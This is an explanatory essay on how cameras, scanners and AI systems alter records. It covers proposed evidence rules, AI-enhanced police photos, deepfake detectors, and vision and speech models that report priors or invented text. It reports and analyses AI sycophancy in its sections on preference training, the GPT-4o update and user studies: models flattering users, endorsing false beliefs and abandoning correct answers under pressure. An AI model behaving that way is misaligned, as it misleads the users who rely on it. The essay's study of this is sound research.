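Proposed Rule 707 covers output that a party openly presents as AI-generated. An expert witness has to satisfy Rule 702, which requires sufficient facts and reliable methods. A party who presents a program's output without an expert might avoid that test, so Rule 707 would apply the same test to the output. The committee collected comments until February 2026. Most commentators thought the draft's original phrase, "machine-generated" evidence, covered too much, according to Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). In May, the committee rewrote the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" and to require an expert in all but exceptional cases, but decided not to publish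 the new version yet. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the earliest any version could take effect was more than three years away.

Draft Rule 901(c) deals with deepfakes. At present, a party who offers a photograph needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party says it is, and testimony from a witness who recognises the street is usually sufficient. Under the draft, if the opponent presented evidence, and not just an allegation, that the photograph was fabricated by generative AI, the party offering it would have to convince the judge that it was more likely than not authentic.

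The committee is keeping this draft in reserve because courts have seen so few cases. *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026) describes a survey of nearly 1,000 judges, and Furman reports that only fifteen respondents had dealt with a deepfake issue. The committee planned to hear from technical experts in October. That month OpenAI and Meta warned that deepfakes could challenge the courts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project.

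Neither draft rule fits phone pictures well. Rule 707 covers output that resembles an expert's opinion, and few lawyers would describe a snapshot that way. Rule 901(c) covers an item that generative AI has fabricated "in whole or in part", which could include a Pixel photograph at 100× zoom. The label in the file would help the opponent show that generative AI had fabricated part of it. But the judge would then have to decide whether the photograph was authentic, when it might show the building accurately but not the sign. The committee also wants advice on whether the rule should cover all AI or only generative AI, a distinction that YouTube and its critics also debated over altered Shorts.

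### Invented faces and a wrong guitar

Outside court, nobody has to justify enhancing an image before publishing it. After the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025, the FBI released grainy photographs of a man it wanted to identify. The Verge reported that people ran them through AI tools and replied with sharper versions, including one with a different shirt and a much larger chin. A sheriff's office in Utah also shared an enhanced picture.

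In January 2026, after a masked immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, people asked the chatbot Grok to show his face. NPR reported that the invented face spread along with the name Steve Grove. That name belonged to men who had nothing to do with the shooting, including the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune.

Using software to reconstruct a masked face is a similar mistake to using it to sharpen a blurred one, though a mask hides more. The software returns one of many faces that would fit the image. Android Authority got eight from one low-resolution picture, but someone who runs the software only once sees only one. An invented face does more harm here than in a holiday picture because the image is meant to help find somebody. It can direct suspicion at anyone who resembles it, and it may lead witnesses who could have recognised the real person to rule him out.

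Some invented portraits may be made without a photograph. Full Fact's *Fake portraits of police officers killed in crash shared online* (2026) found AI-generated pictures circulating as portraits of two officers who died near Middlesbrough that August.

Police departments have made related mistakes with objects. In September 2026, police in Auckland posted a photograph of a recovered stolen bass guitar, describing it as a Fender worth NZ$4,299. Commenters mocked them because the headstock carried the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand. News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026), relaying a report by the broadcaster RNZ, explains that the bass was a Fender, but a member of staff had used AI to improve the picture because the original was "too blurry", and the tool had added the wrong logo.

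In the two other cases, police wanted to add or remove a detail rather than sharpen the picture. An officer in Westbrook, Maine, asked ChatGPT to add a police badge to a photograph of seized drugs, according to The Star's *US police say they mistakenly posted AI-generated drug seizure photo on Facebook* (2025). The program also changed much of the rest of the picture, leaving gibberish on the packaging. The department at first denied using AI, and later said it had not realised that adding a logo could alter a photograph "so substantially", as quoted in Slashdot's *Police Department Apologizes for Sharing AI-Doctored Evidence Photo on Social Media*. Police in Vancouver used software to remove the names of accused people from a picture of seized cash and drugs. Steacy (2026), in *Vancouver police explain ‘made with AI’ image of seized drugs, cash*, reports that the edited image appeared to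 show $50 bills labelled "20". X labelled the post "made with AI", but Facebook did not.

These were publicity pictures, and the police still had the guitar, the drugs and the cash. People noticed the errors because the pictures contradicted what they already knew, such as the price of a Squier or the colour of a banknote. If the tool had drawn the correct logo but changed a scratch that the owner could have used to identify the bass, probably nobody would have noticed.

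### The scanner that swapped digits

A device can alter a record without AI and without anyone wanting a prettier picture. In the summer of 2013, the German computer scientist David Kriesel scanned a building plan on a Xerox WorkCentre, an ordinary office machine. The plan gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the scan showed 14.13 for all three. The digits were crisp and properly aligned, and the error was noticeable only because the rooms were visibly different in size.

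The cause was a compression method called JBIG2, which saves space by storing similar shapes once. The software cuts the page into small patches, many of which contain a single character. It compares each new patch $B$ with the patches $A$ it has already stored, and reuses one if

$$d(A,B)\le\theta$$

where $d$ measures how much the two differ and $\theta$ is the tolerance. On a page full of the letter "e", this works very well. But suppose that a small 6 and a small 8 each fill a patch of 140 pixels and differ in only five of them, or 3.6%. With a tolerance of 5%, the software treats them as the same character and prints an 8 where the page had a 6.

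Readers can normally tell when a scan is poor, because a smudged digit looks smudged. In this case, the scanner replaced digits with clean copies of other digits from the same page, so readers had no visible reason to doubt the wrong ones. Kriesel also found altered figures in a table of costs, which had no drawing of a room to check them against.

Xerox first pointed out that the machine's settings included a warning about character substitution for the mode that produced the smallest files. Kriesel then reproduced the fault in other modes, including the factory default, and Xerox acknowledged a software bug and issued a fix.

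The scanner had no learned prior, and its makers wanted small files, not user approval, so its errors weren't sycophancy. But people relying on the scan had the same problem as someone reading a sharpened licence plate. They saw a plausible character, with no sign that the machine had chosen it. Such errors are as hard to see as those of a device built to please its users, although knowing their cause helps to fix them.

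### What picture desks allow

News agencies have long had rules against altering photographs. The Associated Press lets photographers crop a picture and make modest corrections to its tone and colour, but forbids them to add or remove anything, or even to correct red eyes. In 2023 it also barred the use of generative AI to add or remove elements. In 2015 Reuters told its freelancers to stop sending pictures they had developed from raw files and to send the camera's own JPEGs instead, with minimal changes.

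These rules were designed for a camera that records and a photographer who might try to improve the result. On a phone, the first file the photographer sees has already been through merging, local tone mapping and sharpening. A rule like Reuters's stops photographers from altering a picture to suit their taste, but it doesn't stop the phone's manufacturer from doing so. The AP's ban covers a generated letter no matter who caused it, though an editor can enforce the ban only if the photographer discloses or the file shows that a model was involved.

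World Press Photo, which runs a photojournalism contest, makes a more useful distinction. Since late 2023 it has excluded enlargement tools such as Topaz Photo AI because they introduce new information, but it allows some AI-based noise reduction. The same distinction would apply to phones if manufacturers said which of their processing steps introduce new information.

### Detectors and real phone photographs

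An editor or a court might want to use software to tell real photographs from generated ones. In *LAION-Mobile*, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) tested how often such software mislabels real phone photographs as generated. They compiled a list of 935,399 smartphone photographs from the web and ran twelve detectors on a sample of 9,115, except for one very slow detector, which they ran on only 738. Eleven of the detectors were published methods, and the twelfth was the researchers' own variant of one of them.

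A detector gives each image a score, and somebody has to choose the score above which an image counts as fake. The researchers set that threshold at the point where a detector wrongly flags real images as often as it misses fake ones. They did this twice, once on a test set built from the output of an older type of image generator and once on modern material. With the older threshold, five detectors looked almost usable. The modern threshold changed that:

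| Detector | Chance of ranking a modern fake above a real image | Real phone photos flagged, older threshold | Real phone photos flagged, modern threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 60% | 0.2% | 39.1% |
| CLIP-RB | 52% | 6.1% | 42.9% |
| IAPL | 51% | 2.1% | 89.3% |
| CNNDetection | 47% | 10.5% | 17.4% |
| Effort | 46% | 3.6% | 91.3% |

The best of the twelve detectors scored 62% in the first column, where guessing would score 50%. Across the twelve, false alarm rates at the modern threshold ranged from 17% to 91%. With a stricter threshold that flags only 5% of real images, even the best detector catches only 13.5% of the fakes. A picture desk that received 980 real photographs and 20 generated ones would then flag 49 of the real ones and catch about three of the generated ones.

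Von Stryk and Keuper compared phones with heavy neural processing and phones with none. Two detectors made more false alarms on the phones with heavy processing, four made fewer, and six showed no clear difference. An earlier paper that Keuper co-wrote had predicted that heavier processing would cause more false alarms, but these results don't support that. Newer processing may remove noise that some detectors mistake for a sign of AI.

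The study also cannot settle the matter for phones on sale now. The most common model in the collection is the iPhone 6, from 2014. Of the images the researchers could match to a phone's release year, 212 (0.03%) came from phones released in 2021 or later. All the phones counted as heavily processed date from 2018 to 2020, before manufacturers began using diffusion models for zoom. The researchers plan to photograph scenes with current phones and keep both the raw and processed versions, which would allow a proper comparison.

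Even a perfect detector would give a court only part of what it wants to know. The study counts a picture as real if a camera captured the scene, whatever the phone did to it afterwards. That definition is sensible for catching fakes, but a picture that meets it can still contain a wrong digit.

### What was in the hand

How far a processed picture can settle a dispute depends largely on how many pixels cover the disputed object. At a distance of 20 metres, a typical phone's main camera captures a scene about 28 metres wide in an image about 4,000 pixels wide. A person 1.7 metres tall covers about 245 pixels from head to foot, and a phone or small pistol 15 centimetres long covers about 21. The letters on a British number plate are about 11 pixels high, with strokes about two pixels wide. At 60 metres, the person still covers about 80 pixels, but the phone or pistol covers only about seven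 and the letters are fewer than four pixels high.

Ordinary merging, smoothing and sharpening alter details a few pixels across, so they rarely change whether a photograph shows that a person was there, roughly where they stood, or whether they were facing a car. Two witnesses who disagree about those things can both rely on a heavily processed photograph. Colour needs more caution because the phone had to estimate the colour of the light.

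Viewers rely on the smallest details in a picture to identify what a person was holding, tell whether a mark on the face was a bruise, or read the words on a sign. Noise reduction can erase those details, and a generative model can replace them. Even a sharp picture therefore needs other evidence to settle such questions, such as the unprocessed frame, a signed original, a second camera or the object itself. The manager of the guitar shop in Auckland could correct the police because he had seen the bass.

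## How preference training makes language models agree with users

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train these models to give answers that people like, partly with pairwise preference tests like the ones Brownlee ran for cameras. Someone comparing two answers about drug interactions or a stranger's quarrel often has nothing to check them against.

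### From a choice between two answers to a trained model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns a basic language model into ChatGPT. Developers first fine-tune the model on good example answers, written by people or by other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt and the training software scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

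People can't score every answer in this loop, so developers train a reward model to predict which answers people would prefer. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. The usual formula is Bradley–Terry, as in the camera ratings, with the score $r(x,y)$ of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ in place of a photo's rating. The difference between two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true, so truth affects the score only if it affects which answer the raters pick.

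Finally, developers train the language model to score well without drifting too far from its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of this step:

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

$\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the probability of an answer before this training, and $\pi_\beta$ is the probability afterwards. A larger $\beta$ means stronger training, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

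Suppose that before preference training, a model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time. Raters who can't check the facts choose the agreeable answer in 60% of comparisons. Its score is therefore higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, and each unit of $\beta$ multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. With $\beta$ at 1, the model agrees 39% of the time. With $\beta$ at 5, it agrees 76% of the time. If raters had instead chosen the correction in 60% of comparisons, training with $\beta$ at 5 would have reduced agreement to 5%.

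Shapira and colleagues prove that training increases agreement exactly when agreeable answers have a higher average value of $e^{\beta r}$ than corrections do. As $\beta$ grows, this average depends more on the highest scores, so a few very persuasive flattering answers can outweigh many dull ones. But if the model almost never agreed with the false belief before training, training has little agreement to amplify.

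### Raters who could not look things up

The best-known early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The researchers asked for comments on poems, arguments and maths solutions, then repeated the request with a remark such as "I really like the poem". The comments became more positive, though the work was the same. When the researchers responded to answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

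*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* examined whether human raters had encouraged models to agree with users, using 15,000 pairs of answers from data that Anthropic had used in training. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness and whether an answer matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model then predicted the raters' choices from these features and was right 71.3% of the time on pairs it hadn't seen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, though no feature changed an answer's chances by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers, a preference that conflicts with favouring agreement only when the user is wrong.

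A further experiment used 266 common misconceptions to compare sycophantic answers with corrections. Claude 2's reward model scored a convincing answer that endorsed the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still won 45% of the time. Human raters, who weren't allowed to use the internet, also usually chose the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

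These raters did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, so a wish to be agreed with can't explain their choices. They had trouble telling a good argument for something true from a good argument for something false. The test was demanding because the researchers generated 4,096 sycophantic answers to each misconception and used a reward model to pick the most convincing. Raters would probably choose ordinary sycophantic answers less often.

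The same study found that training against a reward model does not always increase sycophancy. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers reduced two kinds of sycophancy, while reinforcement learning increased two. A reward model scores many qualities at once, and some of them count against an answer that agrees with a mistake.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, and according to OpenAI it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions in response, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

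OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second explains that OpenAI combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

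A made-up example shows how adding a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can lead a model to flatter them. Suppose the main signal scores an honest correction one point above a flattering reply, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply two points above the correction. Once the thumbs signal has more than a third of the total weight, the flattering reply gets the higher combined score, even though the main signal still scores the correction higher.

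Unlike the ratings in Sharma's experiment, thumbs ratings come from the person who stated the belief, who may be unable to check the answer and may also enjoy hearing that they were right.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy, which no test in the launch process measured. OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' impressions because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The AI newsletter Interconnects was somewhat sympathetic, noting that odd models are common during development and that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with them.

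OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. The same update changed several things, including how the model used its memory of earlier chats, so the accounts can't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed. They explain the decision to launch much more clearly. The company promised to add sycophancy tests and to block future launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

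### Whether people prefer to be flattered

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reported tests of 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Those whose chatbot endorsed their actions rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. In letters to the other person, 50% of them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those whose chatbot had criticised them. Across the experiments, people rated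 the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality and often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective" or "fair".

The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval, with no neutral version, so the ratings partly measure how much people dislike criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a test with a neutral option, in which 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

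Other results suggest that the appetite for flattery has a limit. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, four sets of instructions and measured its behaviour on published tests:

| Instructions | Validated the user | Accepted the user's framing | Cleared both sides of a dispute | Correct after repeated pushback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
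| Put accuracy first | 50% | 20% | 19% | 82% |
| None (default) | 78% | 50% | 25% | 60% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 94% | 59% | 41% | 45% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 94% | 72% | 63% | 9% |

All four versions scored between 53% and 54% on neutral knowledge questions. The instructions therefore changed how readily the model abandoned a correct answer without changing its knowledge.

Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. They gave the accurate version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. They were less satisfied with the accurate version than with any of the others, but neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the default. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the model expressed it. The researchers measured accuracy on different tasks, so nobody in the study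 knowingly preferred a wrong answer.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that people considered a chatbot less useful and less enjoyable when it was made more sycophantic. Their 1,500 participants made decisions about matters such as investments and charitable giving, some after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was already 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's initial leaning. The camera votes showed a similar limit, since brighter photos won but an overexposed one came second to last.

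A more hopeful result from the study is that the ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82.3% of 249 experts had predicted that it would drive them apart. Extra sycophancy weakened this effect without reversing it. A chatbot can favour someone's view and still tell them facts they hadn't considered. This probably helps more with an investment decision than with a quarrel the chatbot has heard only one side of.

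Developers don't seem to be making their models steadily more flattering, either. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no upward trend in sycophancy over time. But user ratings are a poor way to detect existing sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. Most could not tell the two apart, and they rated both highly.

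### How much of the blame belongs to preference training

Raters have a fairly weak preference for agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three sets of human comparisons. Raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and only 1.5 in a dataset designed to capture diverse values. Much of this difference came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

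The results also depended on the raters and the task. When users made wrong moral claims, the difference was 23.4 points in favour of agreeable answers on Chatbot Arena, but 2.3 points against them in the diverse-values data. Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't remove the problem. In a small model trained with AI judges, scoring guides that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness produced 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement than guides that played those values down.

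Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) present a more direct challenge in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They tested three small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. After fine-tuning on example answers but before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

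This is good evidence that preference training is not the only source of sycophancy, but raters may still be partly responsible. Many of the example answers came from larger models that had been through preference training, so the small models may have picked up raters' preferences indirectly. In all three models' preference data, the chosen answers also tended to be more sycophantic than the rejected ones. Both findings are compatible with Shapira and colleagues' theory that preference training amplifies a tendency the model already has.

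### How far the comparison with cameras holds

Camera tests and chatbot training can both rely on people to choose the output they prefer. Brownlee's voters and Sharma's raters could penalise obvious faults, but neither group could reliably penalise plausible mistakes.

The products also passed tests that did not cover these behaviors. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before the GPT-4o launch, and ComputerBase's readers had no photo of the kind that triggered the Xiaomi's moon mode. But OpenAI has said that it approved the launch because users liked the product, while no phone maker discussed here has published a comparable account.

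The biggest difference between a phone camera and a chatbot is that a chatbot can adapt to what one person says. Phone makers tune cameras for whole populations, and a camera doesn't change a picture to match its owner's memory. If two drivers look at the same phone photograph of their collision, the phone may have smoothed the dent or sharpened a number plate into the wrong letters, but both drivers see the same errors. If each driver describes the crash to a chatbot, it may tell both of them that they were not at fault. GPT-5.4-mini similarly sided with both parties in a quarter of the 1,591 disputes that Naveed and Fain presented to it from each side's perspective.

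Google and Apple responded to varied tastes by offering more camera styles, and OpenAI similarly promised more personalisation after the GPT-4o episode because one default couldn't suit 500 million weekly users. Letting people choose a chatbot's tone is much like offering a camera style, but giving the chatbot information about the person is riskier. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that adding a user profile just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points across 14 models.

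A phone camera can save its sensor data, as with Apple's signed negatives, so anyone can later compare the finished picture with what the sensor recorded. A chatbot has no such reference, because even the model before preference training has never measured anything. The models tested by Yang and colleagues often abandoned correct answers under pressure even before fine-tuning. This difference between cameras and chatbots is smaller when a chatbot describes an image or summarises a recording, because the user can keep the original.

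For other questions, the nearest substitute is to ask twice, once with the user's opinion and once without it, as Sharma and colleagues did with the poems. Anyone can do this in a new chat, as long as the chatbot doesn't remember the first one. Neither answer is an original to check the other against, so a difference shows that the opinion changed the answer, but not which answer is better. Sometimes the user's opinion comes with evidence that should change the answer.

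### Whether "sycophancy" is the right word for a camera

Someone could object that only the chatbot can be called sycophantic. A sycophant works out what a particular person wants to hear and says it. A camera has no information about its owner's beliefs, and it applies the same tone curve to a face and a lemon. Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user has expressed, and by that definition a camera can't be sycophantic.

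Other definitions are about approval. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a system that exploits "quirks in the human evaluators" to look preferable without getting better. A system can do this without modeling the individual user, because the people who tune it can build in what they know users like. For example, a manufacturer that learns its customers prefer lighter faces can set its cameras to lighten everyone's. The GPT-4o update was partly a case of this too, since OpenAI had changed the default personality that all its users shared.

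Calling a camera sycophantic requires different evidence from calling a chatbot sycophantic. For a camera setting, the evidence has to come from the manufacturer's reasons for choosing it. With a chatbot, a tester can change the user's stated opinion and see whether the answer follows. The word also has associations that don't suit a camera. In tests for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people judged chatbots on uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. A phone that lightens a face shows none of these, so its owner has even less reason to suspect flattery.

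## AI tools that describe images and transcribe speech

A tool that describes a photograph or transcribes a conversation is a recording device that produces text, which its user can check against the original photo or audio.

These tools can report what is usual, or what the user suggests, instead of what is there. The two errors are easy to confuse because they can produce the same sentence. Suppose the owner of a chair that has lost a leg sends a photo and asks whether all four legs look straight. If the tool answers that all four do, it may have relied on what chairs are normally like or on the question's assumption that there are four legs. A more neutral question would help only in the second case.

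### Animals with an extra leg

In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo, Dang and colleagues tested five vision-language models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on altered images of familiar things. They had an image generator add one leg to each of 91 animals, giving 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals, and checked the pictures by hand. Other pictures showed an Adidas-like logo with four stripes, flags with a star or stripe too many or too few, and chessboards with a piece missing. They asked the models neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

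The models made no mistakes on the unaltered pictures. On the altered ones, they were right 17% of the time overall and 2% of the time for the animals, and about 76% of their answers gave the usual number. The 17% overstates their accuracy because it includes yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which they scored 51%, about the same as guessing. They averaged 11% on the other six kinds of picture.

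In this experiment, as in the blurred-moon test, the picture contradicted what the system had learned to expect. An ordinary photo of a dog can't show whether a model is counting the legs or remembering how many legs dogs have, because both give four.

The extra leg is in plain view, though, so it is closer to the grey square than to the blurred craters. Vo and colleagues found that a simple classifier could identify the number of legs from the output of the models' vision components 95% of the time, so the information had entered the models and they failed to use it. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by sampling several answers to each question. With eight attempts instead of one, three models were 15 to 22 percentage points more likely to give the right answer at least once. This is weaker evidence than the classifier result, since extra attempts also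 give a model more chances to guess correctly.

### How newer models do

Scores on this test have risen a lot. *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash gets 60.3% on Vo and colleagues' pictures, but doesn't say how much of the improvement is on questions about legs.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and cleaner test, with 554 matched pairs of pictures. In each pair, one picture shows a familiar thing with its normal parts, and an edited copy changes the number of one part, for example by giving a rabbit four ears. People got 98.9% of the normal pictures and 97.5% of the edited ones right, so the edits were not hard to see. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones. They gave the usual number for 39.1% of the edited pictures and some other wrong number for only 11.4%. If the models had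 just been bad at counting, their wrong answers would have been more spread out.

Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had the highest score on normal pictures, 96.9%, but got 47.5% on edited ones, so a buyer who tried it only on ordinary photos would have a poor idea of how it handles unusual ones. The researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning for these results. Turning it on for four models raised their average on edited pictures by 3.8 points. Warning all the models that some images were digitally altered raised the average on those pictures by 4.3 points.

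The models were much worse at detecting missing parts than extra ones. They gave the usual number for 64% to 67% of pictures with a part removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with a part added. This matters to anyone who wants to use a description as evidence, because damage and theft usually leave something missing.

The results look far more discouraging on Lan and colleagues' own test, where six models averaged between 18% and 31%. But the test includes only questions that Gemini 3.5 Flash had answered wrongly, so the scores don't measure how often models fail in general. They do show that the other five models share many of Gemini's weaknesses.

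### Blurry pictures and blank ones

Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, studied when a model abandons the picture for its prior. One of their images shows a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder, where most people would expect a parrot. They used only cases in which the model gave the usual answer when it had no picture, then blurred the pictures or added noise. Their results fit the formula

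$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=a\ln\tau-b\,\pi+c$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model reports what the picture shows, $\tau$ measures how clear the picture is, and $\pi$ is how strongly the model favours the usual answer without a picture. The constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ differ between models. A positive $a$ means that a clearer picture makes the model more likely to report the eagle, and a positive $b$ means that a stronger expectation makes it less likely. Both were clearly positive for ten of the eleven open models that the researchers studied in detail. The formula describes a tendency and is no use for predicting single answers, since clarity and expectation together explained only 3% to 10% of the variation.

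Blur can still have a large effect, especially when it falls on the odd detail itself. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, reported the unexpected object in 78% of clear pictures and 38% of heavily blurred ones. Sharpening only the object raised this to about 73%, while sharpening an equal area elsewhere hardly helped. In Alzahrani and colleagues' test, blurring everything except the parts to be counted slightly improved the models' accuracy, probably because it made the animal harder to recognise.

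Relying on the prior is reasonable when a picture is very unclear. If only a bird-shaped smudge is visible on a pirate, a parrot is the best guess. But like the crisp pixel in the earlier example, the word "parrot" doesn't show how uncertain the guess was.

Vankadaru and DuTell found the same problem in three newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. All three were more likely to report the unexpected object when the picture was clearer. When the researchers cropped the picture to that object, the models reported it 83% to 91% of the time.

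A blank image is a more extreme version of the blurred-moon test, because anything specific in the answer must be invented. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) asked models ordinary questions about pictures they had blanked out. Pixtral-12B gave a definite answer 72% of the time, while the Qwen3-VL models declined to answer 93% to 98% of the time. Hong and Quan call it "visual sycophancy" when a model registers that the image is blank and makes up an answer anyway. "Hallucination" is a safer word, since the user has expressed no opinion. The difference between the models is encouraging because it means developers can largely prevent the problem.

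### When the user suggests the answer

*PENDULUM* (2025) gives an example of models following a user's suggestion. Two models correctly counted three football players in a photo, but both answered two when the question included a hint that there were two.

Medical images have received more attention, since doctors and patients often have an opinion before they ask. *EchoBench* (2025) measured how often models went along with misleading prompts about such images. The rate was 79% for Qwen-VL-Plus, a general model, and 58% for MedDr, a model trained on medical images. MedDr was one of the better medical models, which as a group did worse than general ones. Even without a misleading prompt, MedDr answered only 52% of questions correctly. Some of this deference may therefore come from weak image reading, since a model that can barely read a scan has little basis for disagreeing with a user.

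A model that defers to users can still be hard to correct. When Qwen-VL-Plus made a mistake and the user supplied the right answer, the model switched to it only 23% of the time.

Researchers have since tested models under more realistic pressure. In *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026), a user disputes a medical model's answer for up to ten turns and sometimes adds a picture of a forged document. Two of the forged prescriptions are identical except for the diagnosis field, which reads "NO" on one and "YES" on the other. As the title indicates, a model that recognises a forgery may still give in. The paper also cites earlier work in which many models gave in within the first few objections in medical conversations.

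In medicine, a model that changes its answer in response to a user is not always making a mistake. A genuine prescription is evidence about the patient, and a radiologist would take it into account, but it should affect the diagnosis and not the description of what the scan shows. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) helps to separate these by examining the reasoning that models write before they answer. It compares a model's description of the image with and without pressure from the user, and separately records whether the reasoning takes up the user's suggestion. A model that writes "the scan looks clear, but you have a diagnosis" has not changed its description of the scan, but if it starts describing a shadow on the lung, the user's opinion has altered what it reports seeing.

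A question can also suggest an answer without stating one. Part of Lan and colleagues' test consists of questions about things the picture can't show, such as what is inside a closed box. The correct choice among the four options is "unknown". Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 58% of the time, and the other five models chose it 11% to 29% of the time. Random choice would give 25%. These scores come from questions that Gemini 3.5 Flash had failed, so the differences between models are more informative than the low average.

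### Sentences that nobody spoke

The best-known transcription failure involves Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues used it to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings made to study aphasia, a language disorder. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence or made up associations between people. That is about 50 clips in 13,000, but a reader who has only the transcripts can't tell which ones they are.

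Koenecke and colleagues found that the tool invented more text when recordings had long pauses. People with aphasia often pause while they look for a word, so the tool was least reliable for speakers who may find it hardest to correct the transcript.

Researchers now often test recognisers on audio that contains no speech. This is a known-input test with a very simple answer, because the correct transcript is empty. The usual measure of accuracy, word error rate, misses this kind of failure. It is

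$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of words the tool replaced, dropped and added, and $N$ is the number of words in the correct transcript. If nobody speaks, $N$ is zero and the formula gives no result.

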